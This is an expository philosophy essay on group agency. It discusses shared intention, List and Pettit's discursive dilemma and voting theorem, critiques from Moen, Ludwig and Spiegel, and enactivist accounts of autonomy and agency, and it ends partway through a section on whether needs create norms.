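# Can organisations and other groups be autonomous agents with values of their own?

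## What is being asked when a group is called an autonomous agent?

A group agent is a group that is itself the source of some actions, as distinct from people who merely act together. The usual candidates are organisations such as companies, universities, political parties and states, though some writers add ant colonies and beehives. People often speak of organisations as agents, saying that a bank raised its rates or a government regrets an error, and courts can fine a company without punishing its employees. Philosophers disagree about whether this way of speaking is shorthand for what various people do or literally describes an additional agent. Those who take it literally disagree about what the additional agent would need to have. Some require beliefs and intentions at the level of the group, while others require the kind of self-maintenance found in living cells. A stronger claim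 is that some groups pursue values of their own which no outsider gave them. Barbara Tomczyk (2024) defends a version of this claim for certain human groups in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Diametros*.

The words "group", "agent" and "autonomous" each have several meanings in this debate, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

### Crowds, friends and firms

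In 1990 the American philosopher John Searle described people scattered about a park who each run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as members of a dance troupe performing in the park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses the two cases to show that outward behaviour does not settle whether people act together. The dancers are doing something jointly, while the people escaping the rain are a mere collection. Searle located the difference in their intentions, because each dancer intends to run as part of what "we" are doing.

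Having the same goal is not enough for this. Searle also imagined a graduating class at a business school who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate tries to help humanity by pursuing his own interests. They all have the same goal, and they may all know it, but they are not cooperating.

Friends going out to dinner have a shared intention, which the graduates lack. According to Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, each friend intends that *we* have dinner and that their detailed plans fit together. If two people both intend that they paint the house, but one wants it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention. Margaret Gilbert, another leading theorist of joint action, sets a stronger requirement, that people who act together be jointly committed. If Jack and Sue are out for a walk and Jack strides off too fast, Sue is entitled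 to rebuke him, and neither may call the walk off alone. Critics find that last condition too strong. Bratman's account does not require any mind beyond the diners' own. He treats a shared intention as a feature of a group of individuals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that he makes no claim about groups having minds.

A corporation differs from a group of friends going to dinner in two ways. First, it can outlast its people. Over forty years every employee and director may leave, and the company still owes its debts. Second, its people need not care about its aims, whereas friends who go to dinner together must each care at least a little about doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States funding physics in order to win the space race. A graduate student who takes the money, does research on rockets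 and teaches undergraduates is part of that larger body, but thinks only about a career, a family and the mortgage.

Still, neither persistence nor members' indifference proves that a group is an agent. A market outlives its traders, and the traders don't care about its overall result, yet few people would say that a market acts in the sense that a person does. These features show that shared intention is the wrong explanation for what corporations do, but showing that a corporation is an agent requires an account of what agents are.

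### Two notions of agency

Most analytic philosophers start from intention. Donald Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe established what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, on which something a person does is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on the light and unintentionally alert a burglar. On Davidson's view, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event, and because you meant to turn on the light, alerting the burglar is also something you did. On his early view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which consists of a desire for some end and a belief about how to get it. Tomczyk explains that the agent need not deliberate each time, as long as they could justify the action by those reasons if made aware of them.

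The reason must also cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of another man's weight. The intention so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His intention causes the movement he intended, but he has not performed an action. Philosophers have struggled ever since to say what "the right way" is, and the same difficulty would arise for any group that supposedly acts on a decision.

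Davidson then added a requirement that looks fatal for most candidates other than adult human beings. Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, that is, attitudes towards something that could be true or false. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that only a creature with language can have them. The argument has two steps:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it can recognise that a belief of its own might be mistaken.
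2. A creature can acquire the idea of a mistake only by communicating with others.

Murphy (undated), in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the need to grasp mistakes with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. A man fooled by a plant shaped like a woman would have a false belief, and might later find that out. The wasp, Murphy suggests, has no belief and just does what it does. To show the link with communication, Murphy imagines two monkeys of a species that screams at the sight of lions. In poor light, one responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong response, and so has an example of an error. A monkey on its own might respond wrongly and suffer for it, but nothing would teach it the difference between a correct signal and an incorrect one. Davidson called this three-way relation between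 two creatures and an object "triangulation".

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, among others, do not accept the argument. They hold that we may attribute beliefs and desires to animals whenever doing so best explains their behaviour. If they are right, an agent still needs beliefs and desires but does not need language.

The enactive approach, a theory of mind, instead grounds agency in how living things produce and sustain themselves. Its standard example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. The bacterium has no beliefs, but sugar is good *for it* because without sugar its chemistry runs down and it ceases to exist. Its movement tends to prevent this. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined an agent as something that marks itself off from its surroundings, is a source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms that arise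 from its own needs. The definition does not mention concepts, intentions, self-awareness or cells. Although the approach has its roots in biology, Stapleton and Froese (2015) conclude in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* that a collective could in principle qualify.

Tomczyk argues that only the enactive notion can establish agency for systems other than individual human beings. This seems right about Davidson's theory but too sweeping as a claim about all intention-based theories. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2024) describes views on which anything that can form an intention and act on it counts as an agent, perhaps including an animal or a computer. The philosopher Philip Pettit applies a functional test of this sort to groups. The two notions can also be compatible, since one can read the intention-based theory as an account of one important kind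 of agency that leaves room for simpler kinds. A company might then be an agent in one sense but not the other.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

In robotics and artificial intelligence, "autonomous" usually means operating without supervision. Tomczyk describes the working definition, in which an agent processes information and operates in some environment for a purpose its designer specified, and is autonomous if it can independently change its own states and the rules governing those changes. She complains that people who use the definition seldom say what "independently" means.

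If the owner of a bakery with sixty employees moves abroad, and the bakery orders flour, bakes, sells and pays wages for months without hearing from her, it is autonomous in the roboticist's sense.

The bakery may still depend on its members' attitudes, and independence from those attitudes is what matters in the literature on group judgement. One manager might settle every question according to his own taste, so that "the bakery's view" is simply his view. In a different case, the bank that lent the firm money has put an inspector in the office to check every payment, and the board's earlier rulings oblige the firm to close a shop that each director would privately keep open. This bakery is closely supervised, yet it has reached a conclusion that none of its directors holds. Pettit argues that cases with this structure are evidence of a group mind.

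Enactivists mean something else again by autonomy, namely that a system sustains itself. Their definition has two parts. Operational closure is the condition in which each process of a system helps to sustain others in it and is sustained by others in it. Precariousness is the condition in which the processes run down when the others no longer sustain them. In the bakery, sales pay the wages, wages keep the bakers coming in, the bakers make the bread, and the bread brings in the sales. If one of these stops for long, the rest stop too. Suppose, though, that a rich parent company buys the bakery and pays for flour and wages however little bread it sells. The staff may still work unsupervised, and the board may still reach conclusions that no director holds, but selling bread no longer keeps the baking going and the loop has a gap in it. (Whether even the unsubsidised loop meets the strict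 definition is a matter of dispute, because the bakery does not produce its bakers.)

The meaning of autonomy most familiar from ethics is moral self-government. An autonomous agent in this sense can examine its motives, choose between them and answer for the choice, and so can deserve praise or blame. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tied this capacity to desires about desires, such as a person's desire to be rid of a craving, which most animals presumably cannot have. Bratman ties it to policies about which desires should count as reasons, policies that the agent can itself reconsider. Self-government in this sense is separate from the ability to survive. A bakery could keep itself going for a century with no procedure for asking whether growth is worth wanting, or it could review its purposes seriously every year and still go bankrupt.

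Simpler cases also show that something can be autonomous in one sense but not in another. A bacterium sustains itself but cannot reflect on anything, and a warehouse robot can run all night unsupervised but does nothing to keep itself in existence. An argument that moves from "this system is autonomous" to "it has purposes of its own" or "it is to blame" therefore needs a further premise, which is often missing from writing about both companies and machines.

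### Values from within

Tomczyk calls a system "meaning-productive" when it has purposes of its own, or in her words when "the values it pursues by acting in the world come from within it". "Meaning" here is significance for the system, in the way that sugar, unlike a pebble, is significant for a bacterium. The term belongs to the enactive tradition, which distinguishes original meaning, which arises from a system's own dealings with its surroundings, from derivative meaning, which somebody else supplies. When a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, the temperature has only derivative meaning, because it matters to the people in the room and not to the thermostat.

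The idea matters for artificial intelligence largely because a designed system can select actions, correct its errors and stick to a task, and so pursue a goal in every way that an onlooker could check, without having a goal of its own. Stapleton and Froese make this point about the robots and programs that engineers call agents. People outside the system decide its boundaries and what counts as success, and its existence does not directly depend on what it does. By the same reasoning, the 2009 definition excluded the artificial systems of its day, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial systems out of her argument, though she regards the study of groups as a first step towards them.

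One can also reject this contrast. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we ascribe agency to a system to explain and predict its behaviour, and that it is pointless to ask whether its autonomy is also authentic. On that view, a company has values if crediting it with values predicts what it will do, and a chess program has values for the same reason. Tomczyk and the enactivists think the mechanism behind the behaviour matters too, because two systems can behave alike even if only one of them has anything to lose.

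Groups are harder to place than thermostats or bacteria. People found companies for a purpose and write the purpose down, which looks like design. But a thermostat's designer is not part of the thermostat, whereas a company's members are, on the ordinary view, part of the company. Suppose the bakery's concern for good bread comes from its bakers. That concern is the bakery's own if anything inside the group's boundary counts as "within" it, but not if the value must arise from the group's organisation rather than from any member's mind.

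Tests of whether a group's values are its own can give different answers, as a firm's aim of making a profit shows. Every director might privately find the aim tedious, which suggests that it is not merely the directors' own aim. The firm would collapse without it, which is the kind of fact that enactivists look for. But perhaps nobody has ever asked in a meeting whether it is a good aim, in which case the firm has never made it its own by the standard of moral self-government. Anyone asking whether a group's values are its own therefore also needs to ask which test to apply.

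## Can a group hold judgements and aims that its members do not?

Showing that a firm has aims of its own takes more than showing that every director finds its aims tedious. It also requires explaining how a group made up only of people could hold an attitude that those people lack. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer an influential explanation, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define agency in terms of intentions, so a group can qualify without resembling a living cell. It does need beliefs and goals that fit together, and List and Pettit argue that a group can reliably achieve this only by sometimes departing from what its members think.

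### Beliefs and goals without a brain

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an intentional agent by three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. The definition does not mention a brain, and List applies it to animals, robots and organisations.

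A company plausibly meets it too. Its sales reports represent the market, its charter and budget set its goals, and its staff act on both. Whether such things amount to beliefs and desires depends on one's theory of mind. List and Pettit are functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays in a system and not by what the system is made of. They also follow Dennett in asking whether treating a group as rational lets us predict what it will do. According to *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021), a critique of the view, this requires that the group's attitudes be consistent with one another and generally fit the evidence, and that someone be able to act on them on the group's behalf.

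One might still suspect that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers intend. List answers with an argument from explanation:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it really has the property.
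3. So we have a provisional justification for thinking that these groups really are agents.

His evidence for the first premise is that social scientists apply the same models of rational choice to firms and states as to individuals. For instance, they model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The argument does not cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or workers on strike, because we can explain their behaviour person by person.

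The first premise is the weak point, because economists may talk about firms in this way only to save time, and a longer account of the managers might explain just as much. List and Pettit therefore need cases in which the members' own views would mislead us about what the group will conclude.

### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars first noticed such cases in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Let p be the claim that there was a valid contract, and q the claim that the defendant's conduct breached it. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if both claims are true, so the question of liability is whether "p and q" is true. The judges vote as follows.

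| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts are inconsistent because the court accepts p and accepts q but rejects their conjunction. This happens because a different majority supports each premise, and only Judge 1 belongs to both.

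List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that any group that has to settle connected questions can hold judgements that its members do not. In one of their examples, three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore has majority support, yet all three workers reject the pay sacrifice.

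A group can also get into this position gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere. A different majority may have carried each earlier vote, but both are on record, and the party must now either accept the cuts they imply or go back on one of them.

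### Why another voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that every procedure that shares certain features with majority voting will also fail for some combination of votes. They assume that each member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and they require the same of the group's. A set of judgements is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it includes either the proposition or its negation. It is consistent if it never includes both. It is deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others it includes.

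They then place three conditions on the procedure that turns the members' judgements into the group's.

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgements, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

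According to the theorem, no procedure that satisfies all three conditions can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The theorem applies to any group of at least two people whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

The court's votes prove the result for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q together entail "p and q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "p and q" entails p, which the court has not accepted. Either way, the court breaks one of the requirements. The general proof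 extends this reasoning to larger groups. The step for groups with an even number of members is simpler, because "p and q" and its negation can receive equal numbers of votes.

Groups do manage to make decisions, so in practice they must give up one of the conditions. List and Pettit go through the options.

A group could give up universal domain by talking until its members' views converge. The dilemma cannot arise if the members can line up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. Majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle. But discussion may not bring people into such a line. A group could also give up anonymity and let one person decide, which guarantees consistency but ignores what everyone else knows. It also leaves no reason to talk about a group agent, since the group's judgements are now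 that person's.

A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it is voting on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, it can stay consistent by accepting only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. The court is voting on three propositions, so each would need more than two thirds of the votes. All three judges would have to agree, and since they disagree on every proposition, the court would not decide anything.

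### Letting the premises decide

List and Pettit think the most promising option is to give up systematicity and treat some propositions differently from others. In premise-based voting, the court takes majority votes on p and on q, then infers its judgement on "p and q" from the results instead of voting on it. Since it has accepted both p and q, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he is not. Under the same rule, the workers give up their pay rise although none of them thinks they should.

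If the court had voted only on the conclusion, the defendant would have gone free. To be consistent, the court would also have had to reject p or q, and the votes don't determine which. The same opinions can produce opposite verdicts under different voting rules, which is one reason List and Pettit say a group can have a mind of its own.

They still hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, which means that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something about those contributions differs. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) they add that the group's judgements depend on its members' whole sets of judgements, so its judgement on one proposition may not be fixed by theirs on that proposition alone. For example, another court might have a Judge 1 who votes as in the table, but a Judge 2 and Judge 3 who both accept p and reject q. In both courts the individual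 opinions on liability are yes, no and no. With premise-based voting, the court in the table finds the defendant liable, but the other court clears him because only one of its judges accepts q. Knowing what each judge thinks about liability is therefore not enough to predict the court's decision. You would also need to know the voting rule and the judges' opinions on the premises.

Don Ross doubts that group agency requires even this much dependence on individuals. In *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), he suggests that systematic feedback between a group's rationality and some of its members' behavioural dispositions is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious. If he is right, List and Pettit tie groups to individuals more tightly than necessary, but the court's verdict can still differ from the judges' opinions.

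Pettit's later *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives voting a smaller role. It requires a group agent to be organised to act flexibly in pursuit of its goals, and its members to go along with this intentionally, though not always voluntarily. The group may speak through an authorised spokesperson or through a voice that its procedures construct, and it must be able to make and honour commitments. The dilemma matters mainly for groups with a constructed voice, because if a group always says whatever its spokesperson decides, we can describe its attitudes by describing the spokesperson's.

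### Rovane and Tuomela on what unites a group

The philosopher Carol Rovane also thinks a group can be an agent in the way a single adult is, but her reason is that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to meeting the standards that define individual rationality. These include resolving conflicts between one's beliefs, accepting what they imply, and ranking one's preferences transitively, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Majority voting can violate transitivity too. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On Rovane's account, a group with such failures can still be an agent if there is a commitment to correcting them.

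List and Pettit treat the members of a group agent as agents in their own right. Rovane asks whether they must remain so, given that they may be reasoning from the group's point of view and not their own. The discursive dilemma does not settle this, because it starts from members who have separate opinions and cast separate votes.

Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher, puts the unity of a group in its ethos, the central goals and practices that its members collectively accept. In his example, John and Jane intend to paint their house together. They form a group agent because they, and others, take them to form one. If Jean joins and John leaves, the group continues as long as the remaining members promote its ethos. If John and Jane also have a book club and a band, these are further groups with the same two members. Tuomela holds that such agents are partly fictitious. They have no real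 intentions or capacity to reason, because he thinks that those require a biological brain. But they do have real effects, because people act differently when they act as members. (Whether those effects belong to the group or only to the people is a separate dispute.)

On Tuomela's view, a group accepts a claim only if its members collectively accept it *for the group*. This allows a group some independence from its members, but less than List and Pettit describe. The workers could accept the pay sacrifice as the company's position while each privately thinks it a mistake, but the company could not hold a position that its workers had not accepted on its behalf. Enactivists object that Rovane and Tuomela both rely on mental capacities that an agent might not need, and that a large, partly automated firm can operate without its staff collectively accepting much.

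### Do the members control the outcome?

Moen argues that we should stop treating groups as agents, because List and Pettit's case works only if people vote sincerely. He first dismisses the procedure Pettit favours, in which members look at an inconsistent result and deliberate about which judgement to drop. Moen thinks the outcome of this procedure reflects bargaining among individuals, and that we can explain it in those terms. On his view, only fixed rules, such as premise-based voting, could produce a mind that the members do not control.

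Moen's test case is a committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure. The candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks she is both, B thinks she is only a good researcher, and C thinks she is only a good teacher. The judgements follow the same pattern as the court's, and sincere premise-based voting gives her tenure. But suppose B cares mostly about the outcome and knows how the others will vote. B can vote "no" on her research, despite thinking it good, and that one insincere vote is enough to deny her tenure.

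Moen then varies the rule and the members' priorities. If B and C care most about the outcome, the candidate is denied tenure under premise-based voting, under a vote on the conclusion, and under a rule that picks the consistent set of judgements closest to the members' votes. If they care most about having the group adopt their views of her research and teaching, she gets tenure under all three. The result depends on what the members want, not on the rule, so Moen sees no need to posit a group mind to explain it.

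In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but two of them oppose a policy to cut emissions. The party will adopt the policy if it accepts three claims, one of which is that emissions cause warming. The two opponents vote against all three claims to make sure the policy is not adopted. The party now officially denies something that every member believes, although the evidence is easy to obtain. Moen argues that to make sense of this we have to look at the members rather than treat the party as a rational believer.

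List and Pettit had already considered strategic voting and suggested two remedies. First, a group can choose a voting rule that suits what its members care about, such as voting on the premises when those are their main concern. Moen replies that the members' priorities then settle the outcome anyway. Second, a group can encourage an ethos in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of insincere voting. Moen accepts that this would restore group agency if it worked, but he doubts that it would. Members would have to know each other's real opinions and disapprove of insincere votes that got most of them what they wanted.

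Moen is right that a voting rule does not by itself make a group independent of its members' wishes. His stronger conclusion, that we should drop group agency from our explanations, depends on how people actually vote, and his committee and party are invented examples. To vote strategically, B must know how the others will vote and be willing to give a false reason. That seems likely enough in a small committee with a secret ballot. It is harder for a judge who has to publish an opinion on each point of law, and harder when the questions arrive months apart. Someone voting on taxes in January may not know what the party will have to decide in September, so they can't easily choose a vote to suit it. The members can still reverse the January decision later, but if they don't, it binds them in a way that none of them planned. The party that denies global warming is a problem for both Moen and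 his opponents. It may form beliefs badly, but people also sometimes reject an obvious truth because they dislike what follows from it, and the party's official position does differ from what every member thinks.

### Can individuals explain all of it?

The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig instead analyses the logic of sentences about action. Like Davidson, he takes such sentences to be about events and their agents. "The three of us built a boat" can mean that each of us built one, so that there were three events with one agent each. It can also mean that there was one event of building and each of us was an agent of it. Neither reading requires the group to be a fourth agent. Organisations need more explanation, since most employees do nothing when their firm signs a contract. Ludwig appeals to proxy agency, in which people accept rules that make one person's act count as the group's, so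 that the director's signature counts as the firm's.

List and Pettit could accept this account of signing and still ask why the firm decided to sign. A reductionist can answer that the workers agreed on a procedure and each intended to abide by the result, whatever it was. They gave up their pay rise to keep that agreement, and nobody, including the company, had to believe that the sacrifice was right. This explanation seems complete for a small group with an explicit agreement. It is less clearly adequate for a large organisation whose rules have developed over decades and where few employees know how their reports will affect the final decision. The reductionist can still insist that a person performs every step. List and Pettit agree, but they think an observer who followed only the steps would miss a pattern that helps to predict what the organisation will do next.

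Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, offers an evolutionary alternative that draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello. He argues that human cooperation developed in two stages. Early humans had to hunt together or starve, so they learned to pursue a common goal with a partner whose role they understood. Chimpanzees hunting monkeys, by contrast, seem to coordinate their movements while each tries to get the prey for itself. Much later, around 150,000 years ago, growing human populations developed conventions that strangers could follow without coordinating in person. Spiegel concludes that group behaviour consists of individuals aligning their intentions, and that Tomasello's talk of a "we" is convenient shorthand for this.

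She then rejects List and Pettit's reasons for going further. She thinks that the simplicity of describing a company as one agent shows only that the description is useful. She compares it to thermodynamics, which describes a gas more simply than an account of its particles does but reduces to that account. In her view, supervenience does not establish a group agent either, because it presupposes that something exists at the group level to supervene. She also denies that the practice of punishing companies establishes one. When American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, the cost may have fallen on investors and employees who had known nothing about them. List and Pettit reply that holding the group responsible gives its members a reason to change how it works.

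Spiegel's point about supervenience is a good one. A committee's average age supervenes on its members' ages and may differ from all of them, but nobody would call it another member. List and Pettit therefore need the functionalist part of their case, in which the group's conclusion, unlike an average age, guides what the group does and constrains what it concludes later. Spiegel's other arguments are less damaging. We can reduce the temperature of a gas to the motion of its particles and still say that the gas is hot, so a successful reduction would not have to eliminate group agents. She also proposes relaxing the conditions on voting instead of postulating a group mind, but List and Pettit already relax a condition to arrive at premise-based voting. Tomasello's history explains how people became able to cooperate, but it does not settle how best to explain a court's verdict when most of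 the judges disagree with it.

### Where the premises come from

List and Pettit's argument supports the view that a group's attitudes can be independent of its members' attitudes. If enough members vote sincerely, or past decisions bind them in ways they did not foresee, the group can hold a judgement that most or all of them reject. It can also hold an aim that they reject when the proposition at issue concerns what the group should do, as it did for the workers deciding about their pay.

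The argument does not show that the group generated its values. The workers agreed beforehand that danger, effectiveness and lost pay were what mattered, and each had a personal view of how much danger is too much. The voting rule combined these views into a conclusion that nobody held, but it did not supply the concern for safety or wages. In other cases the values come from outside the group. List and Pettit's first examples of groups that face the dilemma are those that apply principles set by someone else, such as prize committees, public boards with a set brief, and trusts that follow instructions. A trust could reach a decision that every trustee opposes and still be pursuing only what its founder wanted.

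## What makes a system's values its own?

For a value to come from within a system, it must be able to arise without any member or founder putting it there. Enactive theorists look for a process that allows this in the living cell, which has no members or founder.

### From the cell to autonomy

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to describe what a living cell does. Inside a cell, a network of chemical reactions turns food into the cell's own components. Some of these are catalysts, which keep other reactions going at the right rate. Others assemble into a membrane, which stops the chemicals from drifting apart and controls what enters and leaves. Few of the reactions would continue without the membrane, so the network depends on a boundary that it produces itself. An autopoietic system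 continually produces its own components and its own boundary. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own machinery and walls.

The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom enactivists often cite, used food to distinguish organisms from machines. Fuel powers an engine but does not become part of it, whereas the body uses food to rebuild the parts that digest it.

In 1979 Varela generalised the idea by keeping the circular organisation and dropping the requirement that it be chemical. Autopoiesis became one kind of autonomy, found among molecules. A nervous system is similarly circular, since neural activity arises from earlier neural activity and gives rise to more. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require every process in an operationally closed network to depend on at least one other process and to enable at least one other.

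Three processes are enough to make such a loop. In a simplified cell:

1. chemical reactions produce membrane molecules;
2. the molecules assemble into a membrane and fill gaps as it decays;
3. the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals concentrated, so the reactions continue.

A "closed" loop can still exchange material with its surroundings. The reactions need sugar from outside, but the supply of sugar does not depend on the reactions, so it belongs to the cell's environment. Waste that leaves the cell is also outside the loop, because the reactions produce it but do not depend on it.

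The other part of autonomy, precariousness, rules out things like crystals. The ions in a grain of salt help to hold each other in place, but the grain could sit in a dry jar for centuries without doing anything to maintain itself, and an ion that broke off would not deteriorate. A cell, by contrast, falls apart if it stops working. In a passage that Tomczyk quotes, Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson say that a precarious system constantly has to "buy time" against its own parts' tendency to decay.

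### Why self-production is not enough

A candle flame also seems to satisfy the definition of autonomy. Burning produces heat, which melts and vaporises wax, and the vapour keeps the burning going. If one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, treats flames and tornadoes as plausible examples of autonomous systems that are not agents. *Living systems* points out that nobody thinks a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself, or that it values oxygen, and asks why we should speak of living things any differently.

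Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) changed the theory in a way that helps with this. As Tomczyk explains Di Paolo's position, autopoiesis is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies at 45 degrees. At 44 degrees it is still producing itself, so by the definition of autopoiesis it is no worse off than it was at 30. A cell could even be autopoietic without being able to respond to the rise in temperature. It would last as long as conditions happened to suit it and then disintegrate.

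Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to detect and counter changes that threaten the system's continued existence. An adaptive cell might start swimming towards cooler water at 40 degrees, before it suffered any damage. Di Paolo divides such an action into four phases: the system senses a harmful trend, a mechanism starts, the trend reverses, and the mechanism switches off. Conditions can be better or worse for such a cell even while it is in no immediate danger, because it responds differently to moving towards the limit and moving away from it. Enactivists call this sense-making, meaning that the system relates to its surroundings as better or worse for itself. Unlike autopoiesis, adaptivity comes in degrees, since one organism may detect more kinds of threat than another or have more ways to counter them.

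A flame has nothing comparable. When its oxygen runs low, it just shrinks.

### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran and colleagues put these ideas into three conditions. They regard each as necessary for agency and all three together as sufficient.

**Individuality** means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up one "workplace" only because an office worker groups them that way. Nothing about the objects separates them from the rest of the office. A clock's parts are fastened together, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people's interest in telling the time. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must draw their own boundaries, as a cell does when it regenerates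 its network and its membrane.

**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system is itself a source of its activity and does not only react. "Source" is hard to define. One proposal, that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, does not fit a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind but still steers with slight movements of its wings. Another proposal is to look for statistical evidence that changes in the system precede changes in its surroundings, but this would hardly distinguish a person diving off a cliff into the sea from one falling off, because gravity and the air dominate both descents after the first split second.

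Barandiaran and colleagues use a weaker notion than causation. An agent and its environment continually affect each other, which they call coupling. What an agent can do is modulate the coupling, by changing some of the conditions under which it takes place. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, then:

- dS/dt = F(S, E), given conditions Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), given conditions Q
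- Δp = H(S) during some interval T, where p is one or more of the conditions in Q

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, because each state's change depends on both states. The asymmetry is in the equation for p. The diver's contact with the ground is one of the conditions in Q, and she removes it by jumping. She can't change gravity, which is also in Q, and she doesn't need to keep changing anything as she falls. Without the cliff edge, the same muscle movements would have had a very different result.

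Cummins suspects this is circular. He argues that if we say a system "engages in" modulation, we have already described it as an agent. However, the equation requires only that the change in p depend on the state of S, and we can check this without first deciding whether S is an agent. A more serious problem, which Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge, is that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable.

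**Normativity.** The system regulates its activity by norms that arise from its own needs. Unlike the law of gravity, which a planet cannot fail to obey, a norm can go unmet, as when an animal looks for food and doesn't find it. This is the animal's own failure only if the standard comes from what the animal needs to survive, rather than from what an onlooker wants it to do.

Putting the conditions together, an agent is an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Barandiaran and colleagues give these verdicts on five interactions:

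| Interaction | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| A person with a Parkinsonian tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |

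The bacterium swims either in a steady direction or with random changes of direction. While the sugar concentration is rising, it changes direction less often, so over time it tends to end up where there is more sugar. It registers only a signal that gets stronger or weaker, and has no map of its surroundings. Cummins notes that an engineer could build a mechanism like this, with one sensor, two modes of movement and a probabilistic link between them. Enactivists can reply that an engineer's battery-powered copy would move the same way, but finding sugar would do nothing to keep it in existence.

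The tremor's movements start in the patient's body, which maintains itself, but they serve no norm that the body generates. Cummins objects that their source is not really the body as a whole, since a tremor begins when one of the body's subsystems starts to oscillate. Barandiaran and colleagues' text gives him some support, because they say that an agent drives itself as a whole and is not driven by an internal module. By that standard the tremor also fails the asymmetry condition, so the objection changes only the reason for the verdict.

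The kitten has the opposite problem. Being moved closer to its mother serves one of its own norms, because its temperature has to stay within certain limits, but the mother does the moving. A patient on the operating table is in the same position. The definition applies to one interaction at a time, so both can still be agents in other interactions. The kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother by itself.

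### Does a need create a norm?

Maturana and Varela originally denied that organisms have purposes. In a passage that Cummins quotes, they call living things "purposeless systems" and say that purposes belong to an observer's description. Varela later took a different view. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber, drawing on Jonas, argued that an organism's self-production gives it an intrinsic purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues take up this idea, and their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

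1. A living system exists only as long as its own activity meets certain conditions.
2. The activity can fail to meet them.
3. So there is something that the activity ought to achieve, by a standard that the system itself sets.

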